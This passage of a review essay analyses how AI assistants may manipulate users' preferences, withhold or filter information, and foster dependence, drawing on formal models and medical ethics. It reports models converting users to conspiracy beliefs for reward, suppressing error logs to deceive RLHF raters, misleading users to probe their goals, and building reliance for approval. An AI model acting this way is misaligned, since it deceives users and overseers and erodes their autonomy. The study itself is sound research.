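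Carroll and colleagues prove a result for finite cases without chance, in which the user has two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second to the first. If some policy earns a higher long-run average score per step after the change than any policy earns without it, then scoring each step as the user experiences it gives the assistant an incentive to influence the user once the horizon is long enough. The assistant loses score once, when it changes the user, and gains at every later step. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he can revert, but the same arithmetic applies.

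The theorem supports the entanglement thesis in one precise case. An assistant that aims at approval has a reason to seek influence over the user's preferences whenever it can make her easier to please. This influence may not give the assistant any wider power, but it is still more than she asked for.

### Derek, who wanted to be a poet

Holding the assistant to the user's initial preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing them, can also fail. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A user named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life and rate every step of it −10.

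An assistant that serves Derek's original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. The assistant doesn't aim to change his preferences, but pursuing the original ones changes them.

An assistant that serves a user's original preferences can also trap him in them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow recovers, it will convert him back. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because each time he will ask for more of the same.

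In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind model a gentler form of this lock-in. Their model treats a user's values, her assistant's record of them and the values that would suit her surroundings as points in a space. At each step, her values move some of the way towards those that would suit her surroundings, and a fraction α of the way towards the record, because she relies on an assistant that acts on it. Meanwhile, the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values.

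If her surroundings drift at a steady pace, and we ignore friends and chance, these rules imply that she lags 1 + α/λ times as far behind them as she would without the assistant. With α at 0.3 and λ at 0.1, she lags four times as far behind. If the assistant updates its record faster, with λ at 0.5, she lags 1.6 times as far behind. Tomašev and colleagues likewise favour assistants that adapt as their users change. But they assume, rather than show, that a faithful assistant pulls its user towards her recorded values. They also assume that people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, so a user and her assistant can stay in close agreement while both lag behind her surroundings.

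### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an assistant whose user can change:

| Objective | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each step, for that step | It pays to convert Bob |
| Final reward | The user as she ends up, for every step | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even with one step |
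| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start, for every step | It can lock in old preferences, or make the user miserable, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help her improve on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, but the assistant must leave her preferences on their natural course | This rules out changing her for the better, and often leaves only inaction |
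| Myopic reward | The user now, for this step only | Clickbait still pays, and the assistant can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version can still turn her into another |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each with a veto | Often only inaction passes |

All three readings of helpfulness appear here. Initial reward is close to doing what the user asked, real-time and final reward are close to earning her approval, and privileged reward is a formal version of leaving her better off by a stated standard. Each fails in at least one example, but that doesn't show that it fails everywhere. An assistant maximizing real-time reward leaves Derek alone, and one maximizing initial reward leaves Bob alone if he starts out in his natural state. A developer who knew which kind of user an assistant would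 meet could choose the reward to suit that user.

A general-use assistant will meet both kinds and may not be able to tell them apart from the scores alone. Another example, about Diana, is mathematically identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired but wants it when she is energised. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the assistant to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the scores and how they change can do both.

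Developers rarely choose one of these objectives by name, but Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble them. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over long horizons score each step by the user's preferences at that moment, which is close to real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. This resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery or concealment has already had its effect. If a whole answer counts as a single step, RLHF also looks myopic. The comparison is incomplete for assistants because the people who rate answers often aren't the ones using the assistant, so the direct incentive is to influence the raters. Carroll and colleagues leave open how far this carries over to users.

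### Why no planning horizon is safe

Bob's example suggests stopping the assistant from looking more than two steps ahead, but this doesn't work in general, as Carroll and colleagues show with clickbait. A recommender can offer a user ordinary news or a misleading headline. The headline gets a higher score now, but it leaves her disillusioned, and she scores later recommendations lower. A system that looks one step ahead shows the headline to any user who still trusts it. One that looks further ahead shows ordinary news until the final step, then shows the headline because there are no later scores to lower.

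A longer horizon removes one kind of influence, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to find strategies that need many steps, such as getting users addicted, and to benefit from them. Some influence is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, changing the user gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefit wears off, while doing nothing gives 1 per step. Changing the user is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

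Short horizons also make an assistant less useful. The physics teacher's trap confuses her students for ten minutes before they learn anything from it, so an assistant that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to set it.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. A video recommender might pick whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, without planning its later recommendations. But its predictions depend on what it will recommend later in the session. If engineers repeatedly retrain it on data from its latest version, then under idealised conditions its behaviour approaches that of a system that plans the whole session. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a system's effective horizon is as long as the longest horizon in its predictions. A developer who limits an assistant to one answer at a time, but trains it to predict whether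 users will renew their subscriptions, may therefore have a long-horizon system without knowing it.

### Help that no version of the user would object to

If no horizon is safe and no single version of the user has clear authority, an assistant could require agreement among all of them. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the lights of the user in cognitive state θ, and π_noop is the inaction policy. In words, every version of herself that the user could become must find the assistant's policy at least as good as having it do nothing. Their ParetoUD objective then picks a policy from those that pass, excluding any that another passing policy beats for one version without being worse for the rest.

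This allows some influence. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the assistant can persuade Taylor to do either. Every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so both kinds of encouragement are allowed. But the objective breaks ties arbitrarily, so chance could decide Taylor's career, much as coin flips shaped the recommendations at Greenfields.

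In Bob's case, only inaction passes the condition. Over three steps, natural Bob scores inaction at 30 and any policy that shows him the material even once at −80 or less. The converted Bob objects to inaction just as firmly, but he can't block it, because the condition compares every policy with inaction, and inaction always ties with itself. The condition therefore favours whatever would have happened without the assistant.

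That default protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) similarly argue that, more generally, comparisons with non-intervention are suitable for limiting manipulation but inadequate when a person's current course involves harm such as addiction, where leaving her alone may do nothing for her agency.

A defender of the condition can point out that a lot of everyday help would meet it, such as reminding Ruth of a deadline that she would want to meet whether she moves or stays. However, the condition covers every cognitive state a user could reach, and a real person could reach a great many. If even one possible version of Ruth would object to the reminder, however eccentric her reasons, it would fail the condition. To prevent this, a developer would have to exclude some versions of her, and would again be deciding whose preferences count.

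### Helping a friend who changes

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people face the same problem and generally help one another acceptably, without any theory of what is optimal for someone whose wants change. A friend of Alice's might remind her of what she had asked for, order the food if she insisted, and raise the subject again the following week. Similarly, societies hold elections even though proofs show that no method of combining different people's preferences meets every reasonable requirement.

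A friend differs from a trained assistant, though, because the friend's influence competes with that of other friends and nobody has spent months adjusting the friend's behaviour to maximise a score. Training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including ways of changing the user that no friend would think of attempting. The analogy is a reason to build assistants that aim for acceptable conduct instead of maximising any of the eight objectives, but developers still need a way to specify acceptable conduct well enough to train on.

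### Judging how the change came about

Bob and Diana have the same scores, so any difference between them must be something the scores leave out. One candidate is how each of them changes. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant could therefore also do wrong by keeping Bob or Alice exactly as they were.

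In the essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by the process that produced it, not by whether the new values are good. He illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and converts its members with coercive persuasion and drugs. Unlike the cult member, the listener directed the process and could have stopped or changed course at any time. A third person comes to love jazz through a recommender system's stream of videos, which Ammann regards as partly legitimate and partly not.

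Alice's assistant does badly on this test. She didn't choose to have it soothe away her worries, and as they faded she lost her reason to stop it. Diana's trainer does better if she signed up for it and can switch it off.

Ammann presents self-determination as only a starting point. It can demand too much. A person with severe depression may be unable to direct her own recovery, yet few would call the recovery illegitimate. It can also be hard to apply. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people's moral preferences are unstable over time, and argues that a developer must understand why they shifted before deciding which to follow. A person's later answer probably deserves more weight if she has now considered all the information and less if she was tired, but the answers alone may look the same in both cases.

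Carroll and colleagues' model could in principle allow for such a test, because its objectives can depend on the whole history of an interaction. The history would have to record what the user understood at each point and whether she could have stopped. Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could include everything relevant.

### Preferences about being changed

Besides preferring vegetables, Alice originally asked her assistant to hold out against a later version of herself. That request expressed a second-order preference, a preference about which of her preferences should prevail. An assistant that respected such preferences could let the user decide which changes in what she wants are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model expresses second-order preferences only indirectly, because a user can score what the assistant does but can't directly score a move from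 one cognitive state to another.

Adding second-order preferences would help with Diana, who might tell her trainer on a good day to ignore her on bad ones. That wouldn't always work, because these preferences can change too. Bob the conspiracy theorist may be grateful to the assistant for showing him what he now believes is the truth, and Alice may later think her old rule was silly. Carroll and colleagues discuss two tests of this kind for nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge may itself produce that judgment, and suggested requiring that she agree both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability generalises Pettigrew's test, which may be why it is so restrictive.

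Kanwal and Tran build directly on Carroll and colleagues' work. They argue that ParetoUD will often recommend inaction, and that the way out is an explicit standard for judging changes. They see influence on preferences as unavoidable, so they would have an assistant maximise its best estimate of the user's wellbeing subject to five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

- *Inner coherence:* the assistant may not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
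- *Reflective endorsement:* looking back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- *Bounded influence:* her preferences may differ from a baseline course only up to a fixed total, and only up to a fixed amount at any step.
- *Epistemic integrity:* the factual beliefs behind her preferences must not, on average, become less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure the assistant is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

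Epistemic integrity is the most useful addition because it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, but a nudge to exercise needn't give Diana any. It would also forbid the assistant from falsely reassuring Alice about her diet. Reflective endorsement would protect Derek, who regrets becoming a poet. But it has the same weakness as final reward, because it relies on the user's judgment at the end. If Alice lost her guilt without acquiring a false belief, her case would meet both requirements.

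Kanwal and Tran accept that their list isn't uniquely correct. They call the constraints meta-preferences, but they chose them on behalf of users, and Alice might prefer others. They also leave open how to measure each quantity, how much change to allow and which baseline to use. In education, for example, they suggest comparing the assistant with a human tutor instead of with inaction. The influence budget is especially hard to set, because one large enough for a successful course of therapy may also allow the assistant to turn Derek into a poet.

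## Withholding and filtering information for the user's benefit

An assistant can also influence a user by controlling what she knows, even if her preferences never change. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some situations, the best policy for an assistant that fully shares the user's goals includes hiding information from her.

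### What counts as hiding

Emmons and colleagues start from the assistance game. In the paperclip example, the assistant could see everything except the human's preferences. In a *partially observable* assistance game, each player sees only part of the world, and the assistant's actions can affect both what happens and what the human sees.

An action is *observation-interfering* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and earned the same immediate reward, but given the human more information. An assistant that doesn't forward a message because it is busy securing a flat for Ruth isn't interfering, since she might have lost the flat if it had stopped to forward the message.

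"More information" has an exact meaning here, which comes from the statistician David Blackwell. Write P(· | s) for the probabilities of what the human observes in state s after one action, and P̂(· | s) for the same probabilities after another action. P is at least as informative as P̂ if there is a function F, possibly a random one, such that for every state s:

if X follows P(· | s), then F(X) follows P̂(· | s).

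In words, someone who had the first observation could produce the second from it without knowing the true state. P is strictly more informative if this doesn't work in reverse. Anyone who has Ruth's forty messages can write the summary, but nobody can recover the messages from the summary. If her assistant could have shown her the messages with no other consequences, showing her only the summary is observation-interfering.

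Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. She is less certain than she could have been, but not systematically wrong.

### Hiding errors to win approval

An assistant that aims at approval has a simpler reason to hide information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied RLHF with raters who see only part of what a model did. In their example, a model has to install two pieces of software and can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log the rater reads. If the rater rarely suspects that a log without errors conceals a failure, she prefers it to a log with an error, and training teaches the model to suppress error messages.

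Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The model looks better to raters because it makes them overestimate its performance by more than the truly best policy would. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the model sacrifices real performance to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the state fully determines what raters see, any suboptimal policy that training favours over a truly optimal one has at least one of these faults.

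An assistant that shares the user's reward behaves differently in a similar case. Emmons and colleagues imagine one that tries to install software on a machine where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With logging on, she runs it only when the installation worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore switches logging on, which lets her see when its installation failed.

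They also prove a general version. If the assistant has no private information, meaning the human's observations already determine everything the assistant sees, then some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. This favours the separability thesis, since replacing approval with the user's actual reward removes one reason to hide things, though three others remain.

### Three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to hide things

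An assistant that can't tell the user what it knows can still help her by filtering what she sees. Suppose a user asks her computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips. There are ten versions, of which only some are available and only some work with the rest of her software. The assistant knows which ones work, but it can only remove entries from the list. She will install a version from the list, with a payoff of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant does best by removing every incompatible version. Each removal is an interfering action, because she learns less about what is available, but it guides her to a version that works even if she doesn't know that anyone edited the list.

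This reason disappears if the assistant can tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has a free and unlimited channel to the human, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interfering actions. They add that in practice messages take time to read and the two may misunderstand each other.

In the second case, the assistant hides information to learn what the user wants. The user is choosing between two computers in a shared cluster, and the assistant will later have to choose a computer for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is optimised for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made the ordinary processor, but the assistant knows neither preference. Both computers on offer are the ordinary kind, so her choice would reveal only the weaker preference. The assistant can make one computer look like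 a graphics machine and see which she picks, to learn the stronger preference.

In the paper's example, the user's first choice is worth at most 1 point, and the assistant's later choice is worth 10 if it gets the type right. If both preferences are equally likely, guessing earns 5 on average and knowing her preference earns 10, so the assistant gives up at most 1 point of her reward now for an average of 5 more later. This is a stranger kind of help than editing a list, because the user may think she is getting a graphics machine when none was on offer. Most people would call that a lie, though the formal model counts it as interference.

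Two-way communication removes this incentive, because the user can state her preference and still choose whichever computer she likes best. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't, because the assistant needs information that she has. If she couldn't state her preference, she would have to signal it through her choice, for instance by taking the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics machines" even if she liked the second one better. Few people would do this without agreeing on a code first. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows that a human and an assistant can learn a joint policy over many rounds, and learn it faster if they share a code from the start. However, the guarantee is relative to about 63% of what the best joint policy would achieve, and the human has to follow a learning algorithm too.

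Asking the user about everything would remove the need to probe, but it would wear her out. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for robots to learn by steering people instead. Pancakes and muffins start with the same steps, so a robot helper can't tell from those steps which one a person is making. The robot in the paper steers the person towards a point where the two recipes require different actions, and it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. It changes the real situation without misreporting it. Ruth's assistant could likewise show her two real flats, one near the station and one with a garden, and learn from her choice. Such probing isn't always for the person's benefit, though, since the same method also helped a robot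 catch people faster at hide-and-seek.

The third reason is that people make mistakes. For example, a user has to run a command with one of two settings. One setting is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with all four combinations equally likely. The manual gives the better setting and how much better it is. A short summary gives only the better setting.

Emmons and colleagues assume that the user is *Boltzmann-rational*: she picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value). With β at 0 she chooses at random, and with a very large β she nearly always picks the better option. If the better setting is worth v and the other 0, she picks the better one with probability exp(βv)/(exp(βv) + 1). With β = 1, this gives:

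| What she reads | Value of the better setting, as far as she knows | Chance that she picks it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the difference is large | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when the difference is small | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

The manual yields (6.99 + 0.73)/2, or about 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by giving her the summary. This incentive would disappear only if the user made no errors. More communication can't remove it, because neither player knows anything that the other doesn't.

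However, the case for the summary is weaker than it looks. The calculation doesn't include any difficulty in reading, although Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread. The manual does worse because the user chooses less carefully once she learns that little is at stake. That may be sensible if she has better uses for her attention, which the model leaves out. The result also reverses for less reliable users. With β at 0.1, the manual yields about 2.60 and the summary 2.39, and the summary does better only when β exceeds roughly 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information of this kind never hurts a sufficiently unreliable user, which weakens the argument for withholding details because the user is incompetent.

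### How much to hide from an unreliable chooser

Emmons and colleagues use a simulated shopping game to show that hiding whole options works differently from hiding details. The game has five products, each worth the sum of two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first attribute, and the assistant sees the second for some of the products. The assistant can hide products, and the human then chooses from the rest, more or less reliably, by the attribute she can see. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

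When the assistant knew the second attribute of two products and the human chose almost at random, it did best to hide four of the five and so make the choice for her. When she chose more reliably, hiding that many destroyed too much of what she knew. The averages at the two extremes follow from the rules of the game:

| Products hidden | Human who chooses at random | Human who always picks the best attribute she sees |
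|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| The least promising one | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| All but the most promising one | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The assistant that takes over gains 0.21 for the random chooser and loses 0.12 for the careful one. The assistant therefore has to judge how competent the user is, and if it underrates her, it will take over decisions she would have made better herself. An assistant without private information did worse the more it hid, but one with more private information had reason to hide more, which narrows the user's choices. In this game, that supports the entanglement thesis, but only while the assistant can't share what it knows.

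### Why a perfect user would never need a filter

If the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the edited CUDA list tells her which versions work, which the full list wouldn't. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, for policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, a different policy with the same effects on the world and the same rewards would have told the human more, given that she knows which policy the assistant follows. Removing the incompatible versions is interference under the definition for actions, but not under this one.

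"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" proves that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere with the human's observations at the policy level. If the assistant does interfere in some optimal pair, it can pass on the fuller information instead. The human can then blur that information herself, exactly as the assistant would have done, and act as before, so neither loses anything. Classically, free information can't make a single rational decision-maker worse off, and this proof extends that result to two cooperating players.

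The proof assumes that the human plays optimally and processes information without effort. Ruth would have to read the forty messages before she could blur them, and she wanted a summary so she wouldn't have to read them.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei's *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) models a well-intentioned adviser helping someone for whom absorbing information takes effort. The adviser decides what information to make available, and the other person decides how much of it to absorb. If there are only two possible states of the world, the adviser should always disclose everything, because the only thing to learn is which state is true. With three or more, withholding some information can help by directing the person's attention to what matters most.

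In one example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam on which each statement is true, false or uncertain. When concentrating takes a moderate amount of effort, the teacher does best to distort the material. She should present some of the true or false statements as uncertain if the effort is at the lower end of that range, and some of the uncertain ones as true or false if it is at the higher end. The student then attends more closely to the information that remains and gets a better mark.

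This result depends on the teacher counting the student's marks but not her effort. By the student's own standard, which counts both, withholding can't help, because a student who has all the material can already ignore any of it. The teacher is therefore benevolent only by the teacher's own standard. A student who expects to be lazy the night before the exam might still ask for such a teacher, much as Alice asked her assistant to refuse her fast food.

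### Judges, doctors and the people they keep in the dark

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in 1991. One of his examples is a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors would give them too much weight. Philosophers now usually apply the term to interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting her, to make her beliefs more accurate. The jury example is unusual because it mainly benefits the defendant. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), defends the practice as a general policy. He argues that people can't rely on themselves to improve how they form beliefs, so others may step in without their consent.

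In *Knowing and Not‐knowing For Your Own Good*, Emma Bullock replies with a dilemma. If accurate beliefs matter because they improve a person's life, then epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism and needs the same defence. If they matter for their own sake, it is unclear why that would justify interfering with the person. The summary in Emmons and colleagues' third case leaves the user knowing less than the manual would have, because she never learns whether the better setting is worth 1 or 7. It therefore can't be defended as making her beliefs more accurate, only as helping her choose better.

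Doctors have long withheld information for their patients' good. Under "therapeutic privilege", a doctor could withhold a diagnosis or prognosis that she thought would harm the patient. The American Medical Association (AMA) endorsed this attitude in 1847, when its code gave physicians a "sacred duty" to avoid discouraging the patient. The AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022) now calls it unacceptable to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in emergencies when the patient can't make an informed decision.

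The AMA still allows doctors a good deal of control over timing. They may spread information out according to what the patient wants and can take in, and should ask about her preferences before there is any news to give. She may ask not to know. A doctor who delays disclosure must follow a definite plan, so that the delay doesn't become permanent. A background report from 2006 adds that a doctor may not delay merely to stop the patient from refusing a treatment she needs.

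Courts recognise the privilege in principle but seldom apply it. A commentary on a Singapore case, *Hii Chii Kok v (1) Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien*, repeats an earlier finding that few cases mention the privilege and none has accepted it as a defence. *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis* gives as one reason for caution that a clinician can judge a patient's medical interests but may not know much about her life and values. An assistant that has read years of Ruth's mail may know more about her life than her doctor does, so this argument applies to it less strongly, though the assistant may still not understand what she values.

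The public seems to distinguish leaving things out from lying. *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine* reports a survey in which 70% of respondents thought it acceptable to give a cancer patient the basic truth and leave room for questions, while 7% accepted lying. Respondents were divided on saying nothing unless the patient asked, which 33.5% found acceptable and 46.5% found unacceptable.

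*Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent*, a 2026 proposal for Chinese law, would keep doctors' privilege to withhold information, but with two limits that would also suit an assistant. Doctors could never conceal a diagnosis from a patient who asks for it, and they could withhold information only if they expected the disclosure itself to cause harm, not because of what the patient might then decide.

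The second limit conflicts with the formal results. By definition, an interfering action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward as its more informative alternative, so it can be better only because of what the human does next. The medical rule excludes just that kind of reason. Some filters are still unobjectionable. A user who learned that the assistant had filtered out the CUDA versions that don't work would be glad of it and would make the same choice. The medical rule matters when the user would have weighed the missing fact differently from the assistant.

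### When an agent sorts the mail

In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) predicts a new excuse for not answering email: "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me." He spent years swiping messages out of sight to deal with later, and he welcomes agents that take over the inbox. Filtering is plainly a service to someone like him, who was spending more time managing his mail than answering it.

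Google sells a similar service, AI Inbox. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes it as filtering out "clutter" and highlighting things to do. According to Android Authority, it looks for messages from important people, such as frequent correspondents and saved contacts, and tries to infer importance from a message's content. Google says in its help pages that the feature uses only the inbox's main tab and doesn't support attachments.

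These rules are sensible for most mail, but they suit Ruth badly. The future colleague who warns of cuts is not a frequent correspondent and probably not a saved contact, so whether Ruth sees the warning depends on the software recognising that it matters. The clause about repaying moving costs is in an attachment. Ruth could miss the two facts most likely to change her mind, even though nobody decided to hide them.

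Whether a filter is a service or a form of control depends partly on who chose the rule. If Ruth asks her assistant to archive newsletters, it carries out her decision. If she asks it to show her what matters, she also lets it decide what matters, and she can't have consented to each omission because she doesn't know what was left out. The email service Kagi leaves more of that judgment to users, who write their sorting rules in ordinary sentences and can follow a link from each highlighted item to the original message.

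The assistant's reason for leaving something out also matters. If it archives the colleague's warning because it mistakes the message for gossip, it has made an error in a service Ruth asked for. If it archives the warning because she might turn down a job that it thinks would suit her, it is controlling her decision, even if it is right about the job. The medical duty to answer when asked gives Ruth only limited protection. A patient knows that she had a test and can ask for the result, but Ruth has no reason to ask about a message she has never heard of.

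### Whether disclosing the filter is enough

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override them. In their example, a user who overrode the assistant by insisting on the manual would lose less than 2% of her expected reward. But she has to think of overriding it, and experiments on how people treat missing information suggest that many users won't.

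In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each person saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then saw more numbers from a computer that everyone knew favoured numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. Suppose someone sees 130, guesses high, and is then shown 110, 130 and 150. The two missing numbers must be below 100, so she should count each as about 70, which gives an average of 110 instead of the 130 she gets if she ignores them.

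A substantial share of participants ignored the missing numbers completely. More did so when the arithmetic was harder, even though working out what was missing was no harder. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see reduced the error by about half, which suggests that many people hadn't thought of them.

The wording of a disclosure also matters. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) had people guess whether 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls in an urn were red. The computer showed them every red ball it drew but only a tenth of the blue ones. The correct answer was 60% for about a third of participants, and people who knew the exact rule guessed 60% in 31.3% of cases. People who knew only that some draws were missing guessed it in 53.1% of cases, hardly better than the 56.6% among people who knew nothing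 about the selection. The vague warning didn't make people less confident either.

A notice that "some messages may not appear in this summary" is a vague warning. An exact rule would work better, at least in simple cases, but an AI agent may not have one that anyone can state. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents, found that they respond measurably to personal information about the user. It builds on evidence that they also respond to text the user doesn't normally see, such as tool descriptions. Ruth therefore can't know her assistant's filtering policy in the way the reassuring theorem about policies requires, and the provider may not know it either.

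She could still learn about it from what the summaries leave out. Each summary could end with the number of messages it omits and how many came from people she has never written to, as a more specific version of Enke's reminder. The assistant could also show her a few omitted messages each week, picked at random so that its judgment of importance doesn't affect the choice. If some were about the new job, she would know to add a rule.

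## Reliance that grows with use

Spot checks protect Ruth only as long as she keeps doing them. If the omitted messages are junk month after month, she may well stop looking. Her assistant then has more influence over what she knows than it had on the first day, although nobody has changed its permissions. Oberman models this process for an assistant that can only give advice.

Oberman argues that being free to ignore any one answer from such an assistant doesn't settle what happens over a year of answers. The assistant looks safe for the same reason as boxing, an approach to AI safety in which developers let a system answer questions but give it no other means of acting on the world, so a person can always ignore a bad answer. In Oberman's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows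 each route turn by turn and couldn't work it out alone. Unlike Alice and Bob, she still wants what she always wanted and has only lost the habit of checking.

### How reliance builds up

Let ε be the user's reliance, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice without a separate check. In each round of the model she does what the assistant recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then moves to a new level:

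next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the share of her existing reliance that fades in a round, and η is how strongly the assistant's latest message builds new reliance. η is high for a flattering message and 0 for a plain answer. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as less of her behaviour remains to be influenced. If ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, her reliance in the next round is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. If the assistant keeps sending such messages, her reliance settles at η/(η + δ), or about 0.67. If δ is 0, it approaches 1.

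A message can build reliance without changing what the user does. Suppose Ruth's assistant warmly recommends a flat near the station that she was already going to view. The recommendation doesn't change her plan, but it makes her a little more willing to take the next suggestion. A safety check that measured how much each message changes her behaviour would find no change from this one.

### What the user can still guarantee

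To measure what the user can guarantee, Oberman takes any goal she might have and imagines that she picks her best plan and the assistant then sends whichever messages are worst for that goal. Her guarantee is the value she still gets:

guarantee = max over her plans of [ min over the assistant's messages of her expected total value ]

Because of the minimum, this measure registers power over her that the assistant never uses, in line with the idea of freedom as non-domination.

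In each round of Oberman's simplest case, the user does either a hard task, which is worth 1 to her, or an easy one, which is worth 0. Without the assistant, she always does the hard task. If her reliance on the assistant is ε and it keeps recommending the easy task, she gets 1 − ε per round on average, so with a reliance of 0.3 she can guarantee herself only 0.7.

He proves that more reliance never raises the guarantee, whatever the user's goal. An assistant with more influence can act as if it had less by sometimes recommending exactly what the user was about to do, so the worst harm it can do to her never shrinks as she relies on it more. The proof assumes the assistant can recommend anything she might do by herself, which is realistic for a language model.

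### When building dependence pays

The assistant in the model maximises the approval it receives from the user, with later approval discounted by γ. It has no separate goal of weakening the user. Its most helpful answer gets the most approval for content, while a message that builds dependence is slightly less useful and gets c less. However, a user who already relies on the assistant second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher, so each round also brings extra approval of α × ε.

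Suppose the assistant sends one dependence-building message to a user who doesn't yet rely on it at all. It loses c now. In the next round her reliance is higher by η, which is worth αη in approval. In the round after that, a share δ of this gain has faded, and the discount factor shrinks what is left, and so on. The later gains add up to

γαη + γ²(1 − δ)αη + γ³(1 − δ)²αη + … = γαη / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

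Building dependence pays if this sum is greater than c. Solving for γ gives the threshold

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

An assistant with a discount factor at or below γ* does best by always giving its most helpful answer. Above that threshold, it does better by first building the user's dependence. The threshold falls if the assistant gives up little to build dependence (a low c), or if dependence builds quickly (a high η) or is rewarding (a high α). It rises if dependence fades quickly (a high δ), and once cδ is at least as large as αη, building dependence isn't worthwhile at any discount factor.

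### Sixteen rounds but not fifteen

Oberman's worked example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. The threshold for γ is then 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909, so an assistant with γ = 0.95 is patient enough to build dependence. Its first dependence-building message loses it 0.1 but adds 0.01 to its approval in every later round, a total of 0.19 after discounting.

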